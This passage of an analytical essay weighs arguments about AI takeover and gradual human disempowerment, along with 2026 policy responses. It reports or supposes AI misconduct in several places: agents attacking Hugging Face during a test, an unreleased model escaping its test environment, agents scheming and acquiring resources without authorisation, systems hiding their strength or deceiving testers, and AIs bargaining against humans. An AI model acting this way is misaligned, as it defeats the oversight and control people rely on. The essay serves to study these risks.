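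"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to rely on it are separate steps. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

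Tests can also mislead buyers. A tool for predicting sepsis sold by the medical software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Experiences like this give organisations a reason to hand over authority slowly.

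Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect an AI system to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. People could also stay in control without approving every action, by limiting what a system has access to, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. AI can also help with defence, for instance by finding software flaws before an attacker does.

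These delays are well documented for products that might harm customers or patients. They matter much less for a system that takes access without permission, because it does not wait for anyone's approval. Trial periods also fail if a system behaves well only until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that testers can solve by examining a system's insides and using other AI to help. But testing can itself cause harm, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a serious gap in any reply to the takeover argument because armed forces have the strongest reasons to hurry and could give AI direct control of weapons.

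AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make any list of things AI cannot do obsolete. This reply gives no reason to change their minds to people who doubt that forecast. A simpler reply is that the least cautious organisations may set the pace. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it offline, and people were soon using it to check facts again. *AI is not normal technology*, another response, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. Both sides would expect a slow start, so the first few years of adoption cannot settle the dispute.

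### A test of persuasion

An AI system that can persuade people has less need to take control by force. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Researchers can partly test this prediction.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the AI raised agreement by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and ordinary people by 4.7. The debaters, who included four world champions, were less persuasive than the AI even though they had helped to choose the topics, had spent about eight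 hours on paid research and could win £1,000.

Many of the debaters then returned to practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their place. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but remained about 4 points behind it. The AI normally replied to each message nearly instantly, with almost 300 words. Its lead vanished when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human typing speed. In the last experiment, which used real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

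Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that their prediction still holds, because they had noted beforehand that people often give to charity willingly. But they also thought that human slowness makes little difference to most tasks, and here the AI's speed and volume seem to account for its whole advantage. This result is evidence against their more general view of human limits. It is weaker evidence that AI could take over, because the participants had agreed to the conversation and had little to lose. If a machine asked a general for access to weapons, the general would have more reason to be suspicious and could consult colleagues or another AI first.

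### Rivals and bargains

If many companies and governments have capable AI, their systems might keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the AIs had goals different from ours and were willing to cooperate against us, because only the total strength of each side would then matter. His argument depends on these AIs not having goals that conflict with each other's. But two companies' systems might each gain more by exposing the other's plans than by cooperating.

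The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that AIs can cooperate. But one company ran all of the agents involved, and they were all working on the same benchmark, so they had far more in common than systems from rival developers would.

Rivalry would also have to work every time. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that a safe first system is not enough, because every later system must also be safe or the earlier ones must be able to stop it. Their ability to do so depends on whether defence is easier than attack, which may differ between fields. For example, nobody can recall a released virus the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer.

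Rivals that check each other may still not protect a weaker third party. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part. Rival AIs could avoid war in the same way by dividing what humans own. People would be safer if the rivals needed something from them.

AIs might also prefer to bargain with people, because conflict harms both sides. Suppose that everything in dispute is worth 100, and that an AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a conflict that causes each side losses worth 20. The AI's expected gain from fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40, and the humans' is 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. Both would do better with any division that gives the AI between 40 and 80.

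Such a bargain may not last. Suppose both sides expect the AI's chance of winning to rise to 95 per cent next year. Fighting would then be worth 0.95 × 100 − 20 = 75 to the AI, so it could demand at least that much, leaving humans at most 25. Humans may therefore prefer to act now, while their chances are better, which gives the AI a reason to hide its strength. Each side would like to make a binding promise, but no court could make the stronger side keep it. People also have few ways to make credible promises to today's AI systems, which cannot own property or sue.

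In this example, bargaining makes war less likely but does not protect human control. Humans get 25 because they can still cause damage, and the figure would fall towards zero if they could not. Bargaining protects people best if it begins while they have a lot to offer, and if it creates institutions that the AI would lose a lot by breaking.

### What the analogies show

Writers on AI takeover often appeal to history. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, suggest that the only state with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. The conquest shows that a small force can bring down a state of millions.

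The Spaniards who conquered the Aztec Empire were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so greater intelligence does not explain their victory. They had steel, guns, horses and tens of thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed much of the capital's population. An AI might also find allies among resentful people, but the comparison does not show how much extra intelligence is worth. Choosing a famous success also leaves out expeditions that failed, such as the one Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528, which only four of about 300 men survived.

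The East India Company is a closer parallel to AI that people adopt for business reasons. It had traded in Bengal for more than a century before it won the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and Indian bankers lent it money. Many people therefore helped it gain power for reasons that made sense to them. But British rule in India ended in 1947, partly because it depended on Indian taxpayers, officials and soldiers who could withdraw their cooperation, a weakness that a ruler needing no human help would not have.

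Karnofsky also writes on Cold Takes that misaligned AI could end up running the world, as humans do today and other animals do not. The future of chimpanzees depends on what humans do with forests, even though chimpanzees did not lose a war against people and few people wish them harm. A more capable species can therefore control the fate of a less capable one without planning to.

However, chimpanzees did not build humans, test them or choose which ones to keep. Humans also did not control the planet for most of their existence, although they were already cleverer than any other animal. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that power comes from accumulated knowledge and organisation. But people took tens of thousands of years to accumulate that knowledge, while AI systems learn much of it from human writing before they are deployed.

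### Losing control because nobody needs you

According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a podcast, Kapoor argues that even capable AI systems can gain real power only if people and institutions choose to give it to them. People might well do that through a series of individually sensible decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment and argue that it could happen without any AI system seeking power.

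They start with two reasons why large institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, through votes, strikes, boycotts and purchases, and institutions cannot function without human work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because thousands of strangers earn money by growing, shipping and making it. The buyer can pay because someone needs the buyer's work too.

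States have depended on people in a similar way. A government that needed taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers had reasons to build schools, extend rights and avoid provoking revolt. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "rentier states", which rely on oil or similar income and can more easily ignore their citizens, who pay little tax.

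The argument about culture is less familiar. Customs, stories and beliefs spread from person to person, and harmful ones can spread well. But an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with the communities that held it. If AI systems produced, selected and passed on much of culture, an idea could spread without being good for people, or even attractive to them. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example in Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

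Earlier machines also replaced workers, but they did narrow jobs such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be able to do the new work as well. If so, a company that insisted on human managers would lose to competitors that let AI manage. People would also have less reason to train for a profession they expected AI to take over, which would make them even easier to replace.

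Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more for them.

### A state that stops needing its workers

An imaginary republic collects 100 billion crowns a year. It gets 60 per cent of this from human labour, through taxes on wages and on what workers spend. Over twenty years AI takes over most work, and the republic becomes much richer. Its revenue doubles to 200 billion, but only 10 per cent now comes from human labour. The constitution has not changed, and elections still take place on time.

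| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Revenue from human labour | 60 billion | 20 billion |
| Extra revenue if wages rise by 1 per cent | 0.6 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Time that reserves would last in a general strike | 6 months | 3 years |

The change in the third row affects what the government has a financial reason to do for its citizens. A training scheme that costs 0.4 billion a year and raises wages by 1 per cent pays for itself before the change and loses money after it. The finance ministry will then no longer argue for the scheme, though the government may still fund it out of decency or to win votes.

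The last row shows citizens' leverage over the government, measured by how long the state could cover the revenue lost in a strike. It assumes that a strike stops all revenue from labour and that the state has reserves worth 30 per cent of a year's revenue. Before the change, a strike cuts revenue by 60 per cent, which the reserves could cover for half a year. In practice they would run out sooner, because companies without workers would also stop making profits. After the change, a strike cuts revenue by only 10 per cent, which the reserves could cover for three years, and the automated companies would carry on as usual.

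Suppose also that five AI companies now provide 70 per cent of revenue. If one threatens to move its data centres abroad, ministers have to listen. Most citizens live on a state allowance, so they can no longer put much pressure on the government, and it can put pressure on them. If AI also runs the police and the army, no officers remain who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Citizens can still vote, but they have lost most of their other means of making a government respect the result.

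In real states, the government's treatment of people does not depend this closely on where its revenue comes from. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and cannot usefully strike, yet politicians court them. These cases show that people can keep influence after others stop needing their work. But no country has tested what happens when hardly anyone's work is needed. Norway's government still relies on Norwegian teachers, soldiers and tax officials, and pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners themselves.

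### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread between institutions through the same connections that people usually expect to correct it. A government can regulate a market, for example, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking.

In the invented republic, the AI companies could pay for lobbying and for the news services that citizens read. Voters who relied on those services for political news might come to see limits on AI as backward. Parliament would then weaken the limits, and the companies would grow and have more to spend on influence.

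Attempts to repair one kind of loss may also create problems elsewhere. The state allowance replaces lost wages, but it makes citizens depend on a government that needs them less than before. A ban on manipulative AI content protects culture by letting officials decide what people may see. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a remedy is only as reliable as the institution that applies it, and that the same pressure to use AI affects all of these institutions at once. They do not conclude that governments should reject both measures.

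### Whether people could keep control

The most natural objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but omit the feedback that would slow it. Workers organise, governments change course, and people often respond to the effects they expect from a technology before those effects occur. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

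This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which societies drift towards disaster without a serious fight. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not coordinate to stop the process, and answer that economic pressure would weaken each institution people might use. That explains why resistance could fail, but not why there would be none. Jedlička himself expects major social conflict, which is not very comforting. A strike also works only while employers need the strikers, so people would have to resist early, when most of them might still be gaining from AI.

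Another objection is that people would own the machines. If every citizen held shares in AI companies, people could still have an income without wages. This could prevent absolute disempowerment, but it would do less to keep people in control. Many British landowning families kept their estates after they had lost their hold on government. Shareholders already leave nearly all decisions to managers, and they would find it harder to judge managers who thought faster than they did. Owners would also depend on the state to enforce their property rights, and the state's loyalty is in doubt. Most people today own too little to live on, so someone would first have to redistribute the shares.

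Aligned AI advisers that cared about their users' long-term interests might help people keep their influence by explaining complicated laws, warning when a popular policy would take that influence away, and helping millions of people act together. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can drift away from human interests even if every AI system does what its own user wants. Suppose two delivery companies would both prefer to keep human managers. Each company's adviser correctly warns that the company will lose business if only its competitor automates, so both automate, although neither wanted that outcome.

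Better advisers might foresee this and propose an agreement between the companies that a court could enforce. The objection is therefore strong when the parties can make binding agreements, as companies in one country can, but weak for rival states, which cannot. It also requires the AI to be aligned.

### Comparing the two routes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many AI systems, and not defined by any single event. A takeover, by contrast, would involve AI systems acting against human wishes and would have a recognisable end. This difference affects what people should watch for and how long they would have to respond.

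| | Takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Likely speed | perhaps years of preparation, then a rapid end | years to decades |
| Warning signs | AI systems that deceive testers, resist shutdown or take resources without permission | a falling share of income from work, and more decisions that no person reviews |
| Why people might miss them | a capable system could hide them | life may be getting better at the time |
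| Chance of reversal | good for a failed attempt, poor after success | good early on, then worse as people lose skills and leverage |

Both sets of warning signs have problems. Karnofsky expects some signs before a takeover but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they think they can win. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal to track seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Agents have already shown some of this behaviour, usually to finish a task. A rise in recorded cases could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, or that more people are using it and checking for such behaviour. A fall could mean that developers have solved the problem or that the systems have learned to hide it.

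To track gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major business decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and how much popular culture people still create. Wages alone could be misleading. In their simple model, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, but they collapse shortly before automation is complete. Until late in the process, workers would have good reason to think that AI was helping.

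The evidence on reliance is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. That figure is old for such a fast-moving technology. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that AI produces a growing share of social media posts. Reliance is greatest inside AI companies, where models write much of the code for the next models, though people still choose the direction.

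These figures measure use, which is different from dependence. A company that has dismissed the engineers who understood its software may use AI for fewer hours than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, but it would find it harder to stop than a cook who can go back to a cookbook. Better measures of dependence would be what happens when the AI is unavailable for a week and how long it would take to train people to do the work again. Few organisations have published such data.

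The two routes can also combine. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it will be profitable. If a society had handed its factories, accounts and armed patrols over to AI systems, and no longer had people who knew how to run them, it would have little means of resisting a takeover. The AI systems might then not need to be much more capable than humans to take control.

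## Proposals to limit what is built

People could avoid both a takeover and gradual disempowerment by not building the systems that would cause them, by delaying those systems, or by building safer versions. Any limit that worked would make premise 4 false, since the premise is that neither constraint nor alignment can keep successors from gaining control. The proposals interrupt different earlier steps of the argument, so they could fail for different reasons.

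### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

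A ban stops the argument at premise 1, because nobody would build a mind far more able than humans even if one were possible. Supporters of a ban therefore do not need to solve alignment or predict what a superintelligence would want.

A ban on superintelligence is hard to write because superintelligence is a result, and a law has to prohibit actions. Developers do not know exactly what a model can do until they have trained it, so a workable ban would have to cover something that people can identify beforehand, such as training runs above a certain size, or further training of any model that passes certain tests. If legislators set the limit too low, they would forbid useful systems, and if they set it too high, a developer could build superintelligence legally. Permitted systems could also do the research that later makes forbidden ones cheap to build.

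In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose looser limits, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and companies would have to show they had suitable safeguards before crossing each threshold. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on a TechCrunch story, notes that the plan lacks detail and does not mention government. Without an enforcer, the plan depends on each company choosing to stop at a threshold it would profit from crossing.

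### Slowing self-improvement

Dario Amodei wants the law to limit how quickly AI can improve AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

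A wait has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest. In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, each doubling of software quality takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and twenty doublings take just under 40 months. Suppose that every doubling requires a new model and that all progress stops during the wait. A 14-day wait would then stretch the twenty doublings to about 49 months, and a 60-day wait to about 79. Each doubling would take at least as long as the wait, so progress could not accelerate without limit. The real delay would be shorter, because the previous model could keep doing research during the wait.

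In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each new generation of AI absurdly short. If AI needed six more generations to reach dangerous levels after full self-improvement begins, he reasons, these waits would add only 84 days in total. He compares this to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car.

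Companies could also weaken a waiting period without openly breaking it, by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as a much more capable model. The exemption for safety work could become a loophole too, because a tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning helps make the model both safer and more capable.

A slowdown only delays premise 1, so its value depends on what people do with the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) argues that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone effectively. Researchers can now study such behaviour directly, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a judgement about research that nobody has done yet. More time would plausibly help, but there is no good estimate of how much.

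Amodei's fifth principle would block the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he gives no values for these thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing thresholds partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a network predicts text before later training. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while reinforcement learning made its models much better at AI research.

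### Building AI that does not act

Bengio and colleagues would limit what AI does rather than how much it knows. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions but would have no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could account for the available data and gives each a probability. Another part works out how likely an answer is under each theory and averages the results:

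P(answer) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an AI agent plans an action. A theory with a probability of 70 per cent implies a 1 per cent chance of serious harm, and a rival theory with a probability of 30 per cent implies a 40 per cent chance. Scientist AI would estimate the risk at 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 13 per cent. If its operators blocked every action with a risk above 5 per cent, they would block this one, even though the more likely theory makes it look safe. Bengio and colleagues hope to use Scientist AI to check agents in this way and for scientific research.

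The proposal targets the part of premise 2 about machines that seek power. A system without goals has no use for money or computers and no reason to resist shutdown. People could still hand it control by coming to follow its answers on everything, as with the adviser whom everyone obeys.

People could also easily turn Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask it which action would most increase a company's profits, then carry out the answer. Companies have a strong reason to do this because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice. Scientist AI would therefore need to be paired with a rule against certain agents, or be able to check them well enough that people could use them safely. Nobody has built a full-scale version of Scientist AI. Developers would also have to show that a very capable predictor had not acquired goals during training.

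### Requiring inspection first

Amodei wants rules for frontier AI similar to those for aircraft and medicines, which regulators examine before companies may sell them. According to Diario TI, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check it for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block its release, its training or its use inside the company. They would need power over training and internal use because a model can do damage before it is on sale, as OpenAI's agents did during testing in July.

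Amodei would also place outside evaluators in every frontier company, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses without doing enough to make the bank fix them. Those supervisors had legal powers, which the evaluators at AI companies lack.

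Inspection would let people catch a system that would seek control (premise 2) before it had the access it needed to succeed (premise 3). Inspection fails if the system hides its goals, if the inspectors misunderstand what they find, or if nobody acts on their report.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

For several years Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could do this because it had made the promise only to itself, and other companies can drop the voluntary steps they took later in the year for the same reason.

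In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei borrowed the phrase for his September essay. The essay lays out a three-step plan: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who had begun work by the end of November. In early December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluator.

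In August, OpenAI suspended some of its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused again in September after more security incidents, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and says that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without collapsing. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume, and by early December it had a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

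Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security work during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a company can use extra time well, although closing security holes is much better understood than alignment. Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

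On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives their reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still comply.

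The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that only the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the dialogue had begun and would include methods for testing advanced models before release.

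Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to a Chinese state news report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*.

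None of this limits what either country may build, but modest contacts can come before stricter agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August, although they had been negotiating the treaty for years.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 | Who can compel compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before new models do AI research | Anthropic is trying it | nobody outside Anthropic |
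| Embedded evaluators | at work in Anthropic; OpenAI accepts some form | nobody outside each company |
| White House accord | six companies have signed | nobody |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | both governments have agreed | neither government |
| Sanders–Casar ban | a bill in Congress | nobody, unless it becomes law |
| California and EU rules on risk assessment | in force | state and EU authorities |

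Only the rules in the last row are legally binding. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce major risks, and lets the European Commission have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. Neither law limits how capable AI may become or how quickly it may improve itself. Trump has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, so a federal limit looks unlikely for now.

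### Rivals who keep going

The most common objection is that if careful developers stop, careless ones will overtake them. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The objection also applies to domestic rivals. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back.

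According to the same account, Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If AI needed six more generations to become dangerous, as Häggström supposes, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each would add 12 to 18 months. A law that imposed these waits only on American companies could eliminate their lead.

Amodei would combine the law with controls on selling chips to China and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. The controls would slow Chinese developers too, as would slower progress at the American frontier, to the extent that those developers learn from American models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this answer about China but criticises Anthropic's wider strategy, arguing that a company that stays at the frontier to set a good example also gives its competitors a reason to go faster.

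Whether rivals would stop depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose that each of two countries values winning at 100, developing AI slowly together at 60, losing to the other at 0, and losing control to AI at −100. If either races, the probability of losing control is q. When one country keeps an agreement not to race, the other's expected value from breaking it is 100 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 100 − 200q. This is more than 60 only if q is below 20 per cent, so if both governments believed the risk was higher, each would want to keep the agreement as long as the other did. But if one is already racing, the other does better by racing too, unless loss of control is certain. Each therefore needs good evidence that the other has stopped.

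### Checking compliance

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said the leading laboratories would all have to join and would need a credible way to prove that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a sincere call to slow down. His doubt would matter less if outsiders could check what the company did.

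Software is harder to inspect than missiles because it is easy to copy and hide. Training a frontier model is harder to conceal, because it takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Governments could register the chips and look for large data centres in satellite images and electricity records. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to check how people use the chips. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors could then repeat parts of a run to check the record.

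This kind of monitoring would become less effective over time. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs a giant data centre today would need one sixty-fourth as much computing power in four years, and inspectors would have to watch far smaller sites. They would also struggle to tell whether a permitted data centre was serving customers or running AI systems that do research. Monitoring could therefore support a slowdown lasting years, but probably not a permanent ban unless governments also restricted research on more efficient methods.

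Measurements inside companies are even harder to check. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI calculated its published loss figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Embedded evaluators could help if they were free to publish what they found. METR's November report on Anthropic shows how much a company can withhold even from a study it invited, though ETV Bharat notes that the report was separate from the embedded evaluators' work.

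### The cost of delay

AI might cure diseases, and people will die while they wait for the cures. Amodei mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, because age or disease will eventually kill everyone now alive.

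If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would let about 60 million people die, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population. The delay would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. Delay therefore makes sense for someone who thinks a year of safety work would lower that chance from 20 per cent to 15, but not for someone who thinks the risk is tiny or that delay would not reduce it. The calculation ignores the possibility of people surviving but losing control, as well as future generations, and counting those generations would strengthen the case for delay.

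A ban on superintelligence need not delay most medical AI. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins and has helped biologists worldwide, but it cannot plan, persuade anyone or write the next version of itself. It is uncertain how much people would lose by relying on such specialised systems, since a general system might find treatments that specialised ones could not.

### Power for the enforcers

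Anyone able to stop others from building AI would have a great deal of power. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to use their many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out. A government that could monitor every large computer might use that ability against its opponents.

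Amodei's plan offers some protection against this. The rules would apply only to frontier companies, so a start-up would face no burden until it approached the frontier. States could pass stricter laws, and people harmed by AI could still sue a company that had complied with the federal rules. These measures divide power among regulators, states and courts, but they do little to stop large companies from influencing all of them. Amodei also says some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition authorities would have reason to suspect rivals who agreed to slow down.

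An unrestricted race could concentrate power even more than a ban. If a lead in superintelligence let its holder dominate the world, the winner of the race would gain that power. A ban that applied to governments as well as companies would deny it to everyone, but one that exempted the enforcing government's own laboratories would concentrate power as Le Pogam fears.

### Yampolskiy's case against building it

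Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people have to impose limits before superintelligence exists because no method of control would work afterwards. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he reasons that people could not predict everything such a system would do, since anyone who could would be as intelligent as the system. A full explanation of its decisions would be too complicated for people to follow, and a simpler one would leave something out. Nobody could verify its behaviour completely, because the tools used to check it would also need checking, and the system would keep changing.

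Yampolskiy argues that people could not control a superintelligence just by giving it orders. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeyed literally might halt in the middle of a motorway. One that waited for a safe place would be using its own judgement, and one that knew the passenger's interests better than the passenger did might drive to a gym. People have less control over the car the more it protects them from their own bad orders. He concludes that anyone who wants to build superintelligence must first prove that people can control it, and that nobody has done so.

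These points are stronger arguments against complete control than against sufficient control. A beginner cannot predict a chess champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can determine how every possible program will behave, yet engineers have proved important properties of particular programs designed to be checkable. Today's neural networks are very far from checkable in this way, though future systems might not be. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people can control what matters to them without controlling everything, as a shepherd does with a flock.

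Yampolskiy's best reply is that "enough" may be a very demanding standard for a system that acts constantly. If it made a million important decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of permanent disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. But this assumes nobody could correct the mistakes, which needs a separate argument. He has shown that lacking a safety proof is a serious problem, but not that such a proof, or adequate control without one, is impossible.

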